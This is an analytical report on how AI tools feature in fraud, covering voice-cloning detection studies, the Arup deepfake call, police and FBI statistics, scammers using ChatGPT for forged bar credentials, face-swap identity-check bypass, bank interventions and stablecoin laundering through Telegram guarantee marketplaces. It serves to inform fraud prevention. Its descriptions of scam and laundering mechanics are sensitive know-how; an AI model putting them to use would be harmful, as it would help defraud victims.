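Developers of voice-cloning software train a neural network on recordings of many speakers so that it learns how voices differ. A user then supplies a sample of one person's voice, and the software imitates it. With text-to-speech, the cloned voice reads a script. *When voices can be cloned* defines voice conversion as changing the sound of a speaker's voice while keeping the words. This lets a human caller talk freely in the cloned voice.

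A short recording can be enough to clone a voice. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned the voices of 100 celebrities from interview clips of about 12 seconds each. Many people have posted that much speech on social media.

Cloning a voice is also cheap. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. In January 2024, a man used the same service to make a fake message from President Biden telling Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. He received $150. The call reached an estimated tens of thousands of people, but only because a telecommunications company transmitted it. The company later paid a $1 million fine for doing so.

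Live face-swapping software finds the operator's face in each frame of video, measures its angle and expression, and redraws it with another person's features. It requires pictures of that person, a fast computer, and an operator who acts in front of the camera. A recorded fake doesn't have to respond to anyone, so its makers can take their time and discard bad attempts.

### Whether listeners notice

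Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 American speakers. In their first experiment, 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. Tang and Groh put the same question to 1,290 listeners. The table gives the share of "same person" answers:

| The two clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
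|---|---|---|
| One person, both clips real | 100% | 69% |
| A real person and that person's clone | 83% | 59% |
| Two different people, both clips real | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners did worse even with real voices, perhaps because they were comparing clips from different interviews. But the two studies agree closely on how far a clone gets from sounding like a stranger to sounding like the real person:

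(83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1) = 81%

(59 − 26) / (69 − 26) = 77%

The comparison is rough, since one study gives medians and the other averages.

People do little better when they know that some of the voices are fake. In the second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 300 listeners recognised 61% of the clones but mistook 33% of the real voices for AI. In one experiment in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, which was not a significant difference. The researchers cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech and edited the breaths out of every recording, which may have removed a clue.

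Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who correctly judged whether a voice was real or cloned 54% of the time. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. The study came out in June 2026 but used clones from 2024, so current ones may be even harder to detect. Practice doesn't seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but didn't improve their answers.

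Even the best of these results would help little on the phone, because nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 calls from apparent relatives use a cloned voice. Listeners as good as those in the second experiment would suspect 61 of the clones and about 32,600 real relatives. Only about one in 535 of their suspicions would be correct. Hanging up and calling the relative's usual number works better, because it doesn't depend on how good the clone is.

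Listeners in the experiments mostly heard strangers, unlike the target of a real scam. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener didn't identify the celebrity. A mother who knows her son's voice may notice more, but she may notice less if he seems to be crying after a car crash. Cloning can also weaken an accent. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as easier to understand than the originals but less like them. A family might notice the weaker accent, but a bank employee who has never met the customer would not.

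Results for video vary more. *Is this real?* cites earlier studies in which people judged between 58% and 89% of videos correctly, depending partly on how good the fakes were.

### The Arup video call

In the best-known fraud of this kind, fraudsters took about HK$200 million ($26 million) from the engineering firm Arup in January 2024. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, gives the police's account of the case without naming the firm.

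Fraudsters posing as the chief financial officer at a company's British head office emailed an employee in Hong Kong with an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. They had made the conference in advance from public videos and recordings of the officer. They gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The employee then authorised transfers to five local bank accounts.

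The employee watched a recording, and the police found that there had been no interaction, so the case does not prove that criminals can impersonate a manager in a live conversation, as people often claim. The fraudsters needed the fake video only briefly, when a face was supposed to replace the company's normal approval, and did the rest by email and chat.

At this scale, the cost of the forgery hardly matters. If each video cost a hypothetical $10,000 to make, one success in about 2,500 attempts would cover the cost of all of them, ignoring laundering costs. We might therefore expect many similar frauds.

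### How many cases the police record

Hong Kong police recorded only three deepfake scams between the start of 2023, when they began counting, and the end of May 2024. One was the Arup case. In another, someone posing as a financial officer got nearly HK$4 million from a trading company, and in the third, a gang deceived online lenders. By contrast, the legislator's question mentioned a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024. The police also learned of 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities, but nobody had reported losing money as a direct result of them.

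Two years later the number had fallen to zero. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) lists no deepfake-related scams among the 11,565 technology crimes that police recorded from January to May 2026. Only 38 of these crimes were email scams, and the Arup fraud began with an email, so few of the 11,565 cases were likely to involve a fake manager.

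The rare successes can be very large. In Hong Kong's biggest fraud of the first nine months of 2025, scammers used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance to redirect transfers of virtual assets worth HK$145 million ($19 million), according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. That single case, out of 32,142, accounted for 2.6% of fraud losses.

American figures also suggest that few victims notice AI in frauds on companies. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), gives these totals for business email compromise:

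| Business email compromise in 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| With a reported link to AI | 135 | $30 million | $224,000 |

AI-linked cases, which include emails written by chatbots as well as cloned voices, made up 0.5% of complaints and 1% of losses. The FBI also reports just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Scammers used this trick before voice cloning existed, and some of the SIM farm's customers used WhatsApp messages instead of a voice.

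These numbers are all probably too low, because victims fooled by a cloned voice may never find out it was cloned. Police don't always look for AI either. Singapore's police don't count reports of deepfake impersonation, because proving the use of AI usually takes a detailed forensic examination that may still be inconclusive, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content* (2026). Hong Kong counts deepfake scams but not blackmail involving AI, as the government's *LCQ11* explained in July 2026.

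Still, even if the true share of AI in business email compromise were 50 times the reported one, it would be only a quarter of the complaints. The simplest explanation for the low figures is that most of these fraudsters never have to pass a check that requires a voice or a face. If an employee will pay $123,000 in response to an email, the fraudster has no reason to stage a meeting.

### "False Witness": lawyers who did not exist

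Forged documents are easier to use than forged faces because a scammer can send the same document to many victims. In February 2026, OpenAI described one example, a recovery scam that targeted people who had already been defrauded. OpenAI named it "False Witness" and said it very likely originated in Cambodia.

The scammers invented at least six law firms and promoted them through social media posts and advertisements. The lawyers' photographs were apparently taken from social media or made with AI, and some "attorneys" worked for several firms. One website imitated the FBI's complaint centre, where an American victim might go for help. Anyone who clicked "file a complaint" ended up in a Telegram chat with the scammers.

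ChatGPT helped produce the credentials, including attorney registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The scammers also claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before they would release it. Other victims had to pay for consultations or leave a deposit to activate an account. The scammers asked for payment in cryptocurrency and for screenshots to prove it had gone through.

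A bogus confidentiality agreement discouraged victims from asking anyone else for advice. It may have helped the scammers more than the forged bar card did, because a friend or a real lawyer could have exposed the firms quickly. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms had state licences, and some of their street addresses didn't seem to exist. Victims could have detected the forged card by checking it against the official register.

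The scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. The documents supported these conversations. The scammers' messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

In 2025, the FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that sum may include what victims had lost in the original scam.

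Political operators forge documents too. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports OpenAI read, listed forging documents and impersonating American officials among the methods for silencing critics abroad.

### Getting past an identity check

To open an account online, a customer typically photographs an identity document and then takes a live picture or short video of themselves. Software checks that the document looks genuine, that the faces match and that a living person is in front of the camera. A criminal with a stolen identity card can use face-swapping to appear on camera as the card's owner.

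Between September 2022 and July 2023, a gang used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for loans from online lenders in Hong Kong. The loans it obtained totaled HK$200,000, or about US$2,800 for each of the nine people police arrested. The total was a thousandth of what the Arup fraudsters took with one prerecorded meeting.

The case is too small to show how often such attempts succeed. They have probably become more common, judging by Anthropic's August 2025 report that criminals were using AI to create false identities and that AI-powered services were supplying such identities.

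Criminals can also avoid forgery by paying a real person to open the account. In the first eight months of 2025, Hong Kong police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering, and about 70% of them, or 3,400, had let criminals use their accounts, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* of October 2025. This share exaggerates account holders' role, because their names are on the accounts, which makes them easy to find. But the arrests show that gangs that can't fake a face can use thousands of real people instead.

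The timing of a check matters as well as its accuracy. When someone without a Hong Kong identity card registers a prepaid SIM card online, software checks their identity document and the phone company activates the card. Staff examine the document only afterwards, so a scammer can send a lot of messages before the card stops working. By the end of August 2025, phone companies had cancelled about 3.67 million registrations that broke the rules, though many of these probably involved missing or carelessly entered information rather than forgery.

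Employers face a similar problem in remote job interviews. The FBI describes applicants whose lips don't match their voices, or whose coughs are heard but not seen on video. It received 691 AI-related complaints about employment fraud in 2025, with losses of almost $13 million. The risk is greater than these losses, because these applicants usually aim to get into the company's computer network.

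### Why scammers still hire people for video calls

Software can fake a face on a live call, but someone still has to sit through the call, so a face-swap would not have saved the Chinese dating-app studio any labour. It would only have made that person look like somebody else. The studio paid gig workers to appear on video and could put their own profiles in the app, so it had no need to fake their faces.

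The tools that C4ADS examined from scam compounds were mainly for translation, automated replies and monitoring staff, all of which save work on every conversation. Face-swapping would help when a worker doesn't resemble the persona's photographs, but a compound could instead hire one presentable person to take the video calls for many personas.

Forgery is much more useful when the scammer has to impersonate a particular person, such as Arup's chief financial officer, a victim's friend or the owner of a stolen identity card, because the scammer can't hire that person. All four Hong Kong deepfake frauds involved a real person's identity, and none depended on an invented lover.

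## Getting the victim to pay

A gang earns nothing from its phone numbers, forged documents and month of messages until the victim pays and the payment goes through. An LLM can help persuade the victim, but it doesn't control whether the bank processes the payment.

### The fake investment site

In romance-baiting, the worker who won the victim's trust hands the conversation to a senior specialist, who introduces an investment site. The site is ordinary software that displays whatever balance the gang chooses. A trafficking victim from a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, told Gressel and colleagues that, according to a team leader, a copy costs a little over $200, including the source code and versions for laptop, tablet and phone. Even if the true price were ten times higher, it would be small compared with what one victim can lose, so AI can't save the gang much here.

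The victim starts with a small investment, and the site shows a profit. If the victim asks to withdraw some money at this point, the gang often pays. If it returns $600 on a $500 deposit, for example, it has spent $100 to give the victim a reason to trust the site with larger sums.

The specialist then presses for bigger investments and says the opportunity will soon pass. After depositing 80,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, one victim wrote to the scammer that they could not afford the last 40,000. According to the FBI, some sites offer loans so that victims can invest more.

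When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the site shows a frozen account, a system error, or a tax or fee to pay first. The fee can seem reasonable because the victim compares it with the balance on the screen, so someone who believes they own $200,000 may well pay $20,000 to release it.

### Why gangs keep people for this stage

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that getting the victim to pay is too important to leave to software. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist who handles it has to improvise, judge the victim's mood and answer objections immediately. Senior staff also run the fake site, invent its transactions and arrange the laundering.

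Suppose a gang pays a specialist $5,000 a month, and the specialist gets 20 victims a month to pay $50,000 each (all three figures are invented). The specialist then costs the gang 0.5% of the takings. If the gang switched to free software and the software lost more than one payment in 200, the gang would be worse off. Falling AI prices therefore give the gang almost no reason to replace its specialists, but it would have a reason if a model could extract more money than they do.

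No one has tested whether a model can get a victim to pay. In the week-long trial, the AI got more volunteers to install an app than lightly trained humans did, but installing a free app is much easier to agree to than sending one's savings. Still, the trial used models from early 2025, and current ones are good at answering objections quickly and remembering what someone said three weeks ago, so the argument that people are more skilled at this stage will probably weaken. Gangs may have a more lasting reason to be cautious, because an AI company can ban their account halfway through taking $50,000 from a victim, though using an open-weight model would remove that risk.

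Small scams leave less money to pay a specialist. The average loss in a purchase scam, where the goods never arrive, is £671 (about $900), according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from British banks. A specialist who costs $250 would take more than a quarter of that. AI is therefore likely to take over the work of getting victims to pay first in scams like the furniture sales that Squire simulated, where models asked for $70 or less.

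### How the money leaves

A scammer would like a payment that arrives quickly, has a high limit and is impossible to reverse. The usual methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Speed | Limit | Can the victim get it back? | Who could step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Seconds to days | Set by the bank, often high | Sometimes, if the money is still in the receiving account | Either bank |
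| Credit or debit card | Approved in seconds | Credit limit or balance | Often, by disputing the charge | Card issuer |
| Cash or gold, by courier | Immediate on handover | Whatever the victim can withdraw or buy | Rarely | Bank staff or gold dealer, beforehand |
| Gift card | Minutes, once the scammer has the code | Usually a few hundred dollars per card | Rarely | Shop staff |
| Cryptocurrency from an exchange | Minutes to hours | Set by the exchange and the victim's bank | Rarely | The bank, then the exchange |
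| Cryptocurrency kiosk | Minutes | Set by the operator or local law | Rarely | Kiosk operator, or bank staff when the victim withdraws cash |

(A kiosk resembles a cash machine. It takes banknotes and sends cryptocurrency to an address the user enters.)

In 2025, Americans reported losing the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, while credit cards appeared in the most reports, according to the Federal Trade Commission's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). AARP's *New FBI Report* puts the losses at over $4 billion for bank transfers and cryptocurrency together, and $737 million for credit cards and payment apps. These add up to only about 30% of all reported losses, presumably because many people don't say how they paid. This pattern fits the table, since credit limits and disputed charges keep card losses down.

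Cryptocurrency seems to rank first in the FBI's figures, where complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses reported in 2025. But the two agencies may be counting the same payments differently, because the FBI applies its cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions cryptocurrency, and a victim who sends savings to a cryptocurrency exchange usually starts with a bank transfer. If so, a bank had a chance to intervene in many of these cases.

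The payment method also has to fit the scammer's story. Cryptocurrency is involved in 84% of losses to investment fraud but only 3% of losses to business email compromise, because an employee who thinks she is paying a supplier expects to send the money to a bank account.

Some of the largest losses involve very little technology. The FBI received about 725 complaints involving couriers who collected gold or cash from victims, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Another 13,460 complaints involved kiosks, with losses of $389 million, or about $29,000 per complaint. People aged 60 or over lost two-thirds of the kiosk money. An LLM could arrange a courier's visit, but somebody still has to go to the victim's house and risk arrest.

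### Name checks and warnings

In a payee-name check, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. This can expose a criminal who has put a new account number on a real builder's invoice. It doesn't help a victim who has the right name and wants to pay that person. In the "malicious payee" scams that Payment Expert (2026) describes, victims knowingly pay a correctly identified recipient, who then disappears.

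UK Finance's figures for authorised fraud, in which customers make the payment themselves, divide along this line:

| Type of scam | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim chooses to pay the scammer (purchases, investments, romance, advance fees) | £299 million | £437 million | +46% |
| Scammer diverts a payment or poses as a boss, bank, police officer or other organisation | £284 million | £139 million | −51% |

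Scams where the caller claims to be from the police or the victim's bank fell the most, from £137 million to £56 million. UK Finance attributes the fall to advertising and to warnings that customers see while making a payment. That is plausible, because the warning that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe account" directly contradicts the scammer's story. Investment scams are harder to warn against because many people make legitimate investments.

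UK Finance represents the banks, though, and its figures don't compare customers who saw a warning with those who didn't. Criminals may have moved to stories that earn more. Either way, these scams declined while LLMs were coming into general use, so cheaper writing was not enough to sustain them.

### Holding a payment

A bank can also hold a payment and question the customer, but only if staff or software flag the payment first. In 2025, 79% of British authorised-fraud payments went through mobile banking and only 1% through a branch. Branch staff can call the police under the Banking Protocol, a scheme that UK Finance says saved customers £58.8 million that year. Victims lost £35.8 million through branch payments. The scheme also covers cash withdrawals, so the two sums aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that staff who meet customers stop a good deal of fraud.

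Romance scams give a bank many chances, with an average of 9.7 payments per case. If a bank had an independent 10% chance of stopping each of ten payments, the probability that it would stop at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The chances that a firm will flag each payment aren't independent. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examined 60 confirmed romance frauds at six firms. It found that scammers often began by asking for small sums, and that firms were less likely to flag later payments once they regarded the recipient as trusted. One victim made 403 payments of about £180 each in a year and lost more than £72,000.

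Questioning the customer often fails too. In 42% of the cases the victim misled the bank, often under the scammer's influence. Some claimed to have met the person, and one supplied fabricated documents. One victim sent £190,000 abroad in 15 payments through a branch, saying the money was for property. The staff didn't ask for paperwork or question why the money was going to accounts in different names.

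But victims don't always need to lie to get a payment approved. One told staff that a "partner" in the military could only accept cryptocurrency sent to Iraq. The staff saw screenshots of the conversation and still approved the payment.

The better interventions took time and were specific to the customer. One firm's software held the last two of five payments to the same new recipient in a day, which prevented further losses. At another firm, an employee sent the customer case studies of romance scams and phoned again later, and by then the customer had become suspicious. A third firm made 11 calls to one victim over six weeks. But a firm that relied on standard chat scripts had poor outcomes in nearly all its cases. The FCA looked only at people who had lost money, so we can't tell from its review how often holds succeed.

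Many victims have never heard a convincing warning. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed. The bureau estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, although that depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid. One woman was about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

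### Calling a payment back

Victims who pay by bank transfer are most likely to recover the money if it is still in the receiving account. The victim asks their bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the FBI. If the case meets the criteria, the bureau's Recovery Asset Team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the money. The team can send further requests if the money has gone to another account. For transfers abroad, it works through the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and foreign police.

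These 2025 results come from the annual report and the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The sum sent abroad is the difference between the other two sums.

| Destination | Cases | Sent | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

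The team had a 58% success rate, but it handled only 0.4% of the roughly one million complaints the FBI received, and the money it froze equals 3.3% of all reported losses. The average case involved $298,000. In the past, most cases were business email compromise, where a company may discover the fraud as soon as the real supplier asks to be paid. In August 2025, for example, home buyers who had sent $449,000 to a false lawyer's account learned that all of it was still there.

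A romance-baiting victim may take months to realise what has happened, and if they paid in cryptocurrency, there is no receiving bank to call. In the cases it took on for people aged 60 or over, the team got about half of the money frozen, or $33 million. People in that age group reported $7.7 billion in total losses.

Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025, the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked with the city's bank, which recalled the transfer.

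The British figure is also 61%, but it measures something different. Banks returned £354.3 million of the £576.4 million that customers lost to authorised fraud in 2025, Seers reported for Reuters, but this includes refunds that banks paid out of their own money while the gang kept what it stole. UK Finance says banks stop 70p in every £1 of attempted fraud, but that covers only payments the customer did not authorise, such as purchases with a stolen card.

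### What AI contributes

The best-documented uses of AI at this stage are writing and record-keeping, as in the mentors' messages and the daily "kill" reports of "Date Bait". According to OpenAI, those reports listed each victim's status, the staff assigned and the amount to aim for. They probably saved the supervisors time.

AI could make it harder for a bank to decide which payments to hold, though it does not raise a transfer limit or release a frozen account. A gang could use an LLM to suggest answers while the victim is talking to the bank, or to produce a contract for the property the victim claims to be buying. The LLM could also teach a nervous victim to use a cryptocurrency exchange, which would move the payment to where the bank could not recall it. How often gangs do any of this is unknown.

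Checks that rely on the customer's explanation are therefore the most exposed. A first-ever cryptocurrency purchase, or five payments to a new recipient in one day, looks the same to the bank however well the victim has rehearsed an explanation. The gang can avoid such patterns by asking for smaller sums over a longer period, and cheaper conversation lowers the cost of waiting. The bank's work has not become cheaper in the same way, because its staff must make twice as many phone calls if AI brings twice as many victims to the point of paying.

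## Laundering the proceeds

Once a victim's payment clears, the gang has to launder the money before a bank freezes it. Many gangs buy this service from specialists. Delphine Schantz, who heads the regional office of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), compares Southeast Asia's crime networks to a corporate franchise with specialised departments for laundering, trafficking and data harvesting, according to NDTV.

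### Mules, shell companies and brokers

A launderer who works through banks needs money mules, who pass payments on or rent out their accounts. Some mules know the money is stolen, while others think they have found a job processing payments.

The number of mules a gang needs depends on the size of the payments. In 2022 the FBI broke up a Chinese laundering network in New York, according to the Treasury Department's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*. It identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million, or about $70,000 each, to scammers at the Cambodian casino company Jin Bei. If victims pay $70,000 at a time and each mule account lasts for two payments, a gang that steals $1 million a month uses up about seven accounts. If it takes $70 at a time, like the simulated furniture sellers, it uses up more than 7,000. Small payments attract less attention,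 so those accounts would probably last longer, but a shortage of mules should still hurt mass scams that take small payments much more than romance-baiting. Those mass scams are also the ones AI can most easily run from start to finish.

A shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business, can receive larger sums than a private person without arousing suspicion. In October 2025 the Treasury sanctioned 117 businesses linked to Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that it accuses of running scam compounds. It said the vast majority were offshore shells. One associate was listed in company records as the owner of many firms at the same Singapore address, including the one that managed the chairman's yacht. The Treasury also linked the group to a bitcoin mine in Laos. Newly mined coins have no earlier owners to trace, so a mine could be a convenient way to launder stolen money.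 Young, Davies and Yan (2026) report in *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group* that the company rejects the allegations.

Launderers also move money as stablecoins, cryptocurrency whose price follows the dollar. They usually use USDT, issued by the company Tether. One person can send it directly to another without going through a bank that might question the transfer. A public ledger records every transfer but not the owners' names. However, Tether can freeze the coins in a wallet, which gives police an option they don't have with banknotes.

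To spend the money, the gang may need to exchange its stablecoins for ordinary currency. An over-the-counter broker does this directly with the customer, outside the big exchanges. Chainalysis, an American cryptocurrency-tracing company, found six types of laundering service in Chinese-language advertisements. According to Asia Times, these include brokers, mules, gambling platforms and "Black U" services, which trade in USDT from criminal sources, typically at a discount.

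Peña Gholam's *Chainalysis*, a news article on the company's findings, reports that brokers have plenty of currency to offer because wealthy people in China want to get around their government's limits on sending money abroad. Such a person can pay yuan to a broker in China and receive scam proceeds abroad in USDT, while the gang gets the yuan, so no money has to cross the border. The broker can charge both customers, so it doesn't need to charge the gang very much.

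### Why launderers leave a deposit

A gang can't sue a launderer who keeps its money, a problem that guarantee marketplaces address. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, describes these marketplaces in *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI. Each is a network of Chinese-language chat groups on Telegram. Merchants leave a deposit, which the marketplace can use to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for. Merchants sell laundering services, stolen data, SIM cards, fake investment sites and, in some cases, electrified shackles.

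A launderer who holds M dollars of a customer's money does better by staying honest as long as

M < D + V

where D is the deposit and V is the profit the launderer expects from future business on the marketplace. If D is $100,000 and V is $300,000 (both invented), a customer can safely hand over just under $400,000 at a time. If everyone expects the marketplace to close next week, V falls close to zero and the safe amount drops to about $100,000. A credible threat of closure can therefore slow the business down before police seize anything.

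Vendors can move between marketplaces, though. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles Tajin, a vendor that sells phishing, card theft and laundering. Tajin worked on a marketplace called Dabai Guarantee until April 2026 and opened on a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee, around May, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026). The marketplaces allow a vendor to use only one at a time, and Tajin complied by stopping work on Dabai first.

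### What the volume figures count

Estimates of the amount laundered vary widely. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports Chainalysis's totals. A Senate Banking Committee advisory gives them alongside a much larger figure from TRM Labs, which, like Chainalysis, sells tracing tools.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
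| Chainalysis | All cryptocurrency laundered on public ledgers in 2025 | $82 billion |
| Chainalysis | The part that went through Chinese-language laundering networks | $16.1 billion |
| TRM Labs | Money processed by Chinese laundering networks (2026 report) | Over $100 billion |
| Robinson | Transactions on the marketplace Huione Guarantee, from 2021 | At least $31 billion |
| Robinson | USDT transactions through its sister company, Huione Pay | At least $103 billion |
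| US Treasury | Illicit money laundered by the whole Huione Group, August 2021 to January 2025 | At least $4 billion |
| UNODC | Scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand in 2025 | $88.3–114.1 billion |

Tracing companies benefit when cryptocurrency crime looks large, but their totals can also be too low because they can count only the wallets they have identified. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised its estimate of illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, partly because the company had found more vendors on Huione.

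Totals can also count the same money more than once. In *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026), TRM reports that Xinbi has processed over $36 billion since about 2022 but puts its inflows at $17 billion. The larger figure is about what TRM would get if it counted most of the money once on its way in and again on its way out. Similar double counting may explain part of the sixfold gap between TRM's and Chainalysis's totals.

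The Treasury's $4 billion is only 4% of the money that Robinson says went through Huione Pay. A government making a legal case needs evidence that particular money was illicit, while a transaction total includes all money, licit or not. Of the $4 billion, the Treasury attributes only $336 million to scams and $37 million to North Korean thefts in its announcement. The other figures better indicate how much money the system can move than how much victims lost.

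### What happened when governments closed the marketplaces

Police rarely catch the scammers themselves. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one perpetrator in 2,000 is ever caught. Governments have therefore also targeted the companies that handle the money.

In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, proposed to cut Huione Group off from American banks. Shortly afterwards Telegram banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, and Huione announced that the marketplace would close. Its volume fell by nearly 100%, according to TRM.

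Much of the business moved to the marketplace Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a large stake. Tudou's vendors relied on Huione Pay, the closed marketplace's sister company, to receive and store their money. TRM's *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that Huione Pay's volume rose by 50% after the ban, then settled about 10% above its old level.

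FinCEN finalized its ban on Huione in October 2025. By then Huione Pay had lost its Cambodian licence, and a company called H-Pay had obtained one. FinCEN (2026) reports that by November, H-Pay's signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches. Managers of one scam compound made H-Pay the mandatory payment system there. In December, H-Pay's customers rushed to withdraw their money and found a notice on its door about a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". The pressure had evidently done some damage, though the business survived under a new name. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that Huione's subsidiaries used, and FinCEN proposed extending its ban to H-Pay and any later successor.

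Tudou's volume fell by about 74% before it closed in early 2026, which Robinson attributes to pressure from Chinese police. Xinbi gained from this. Telegram had banned Xinbi's channels too, but Xinbi created new ones, and its daily inflows nearly doubled between May and December 2025. Robinson later estimated that Xinbi handled $35 million a day. Its predecessor, Huione Guarantee, averaged $21 million a day ($31 billion over roughly four years), though it was probably handling much more than that by the end.

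When asked about Xinbi's new channels, Telegram said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee marketplaces because they help Chinese users get around capital controls. Telegram banned the channels in September 2026, when an American court authorised their seizure. The United States also imposed sanctions and, with Tether's cooperation, seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). The seized money equals about a day and a half of Xinbi's business at $35 million a day.

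The sanctions and the loss of its channels may hurt Xinbi more than the seizure. But Xinbi had started moving merchants to a different messaging app in mid-2025 and had its own payment app. After the seizure, its administrators announced a switch to a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find it very challenging.

The action against Prince Group instead targeted the owners' accumulated wealth. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged the chairman, Chen Zhi, and filed a claim to about 127,000 bitcoin already in government custody, worth some $15 billion at the time. By comparison, the US government estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion to Southeast Asian scams in 2024. If the allegations are right, the coins represented years of profits, so taking them would punish the owners severely but would not interrupt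 new payments from victims.

Chen was arrested in January 2026, the month Tudou closed, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*. In June the Treasury added nine people and 26 companies to its sanctions, which suggests it still saw parts of the network worth targeting. It is not known how much scamming the case stopped. The UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin, speaking of raids on scam centres in general, told B360 Nepal that "none of the operations stopped" and that they had moved to villas and other properties where they were harder to find.

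### Little sign of AI

There is little evidence of AI use in laundering. C4ADS examined scammers' software, but its summary doesn't mention moving money. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, UNODC's July 2026 report links AI to stealing from victims, but links laundering to "new technologies" more generally.

Forging identities is the best-supported use of AI in laundering. Merchants on the Xinbi platform have offered fake documents, AI deepfake tools and cash-out services, according to TRM Labs. A launderer could use the documents and deepfakes to open an account, but a scammer could equally use a deepfake on a victim, and the listings don't show whether launderers or scammers bought the tools. The face-swapping gang in Hong Kong obtained only HK$200,000 in loans.

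AI could plausibly make it cheaper to recruit money mules. An LLM could write job advertisements and answer hundreds of applicants, which is easier than keeping up a romance for a month. But investigators did not describe AI being used this way in the best-documented AI-assisted scams, such as "Date Bait" and the Chinese dating apps.

Automated transfers don't need AI, because ordinary software can divide a sum among many wallets according to fixed rules. The Justice Department's announcement of the Huione seizure describes back-end infrastructure but doesn't mention AI. Coding agents might help a marketplace replace a lost payment app more quickly, but they couldn't replace the deposits or customers' confidence that the new marketplace will last.

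### Is laundering the bottleneck?

Chainalysis estimates that the volume laundered through crypto rose from $10 billion in 2020 to $82 billion in 2025, or about 52% a year. We would expect slower growth if a shortage of launderers limited fraud. Chinese-language networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). They handle $44 million a day, or roughly $24,000 per wallet. These figures show that laundering through crypto could expand very quickly, but total laundering may have grown more slowly, since some of the money may previously have moved through banks or as cash.

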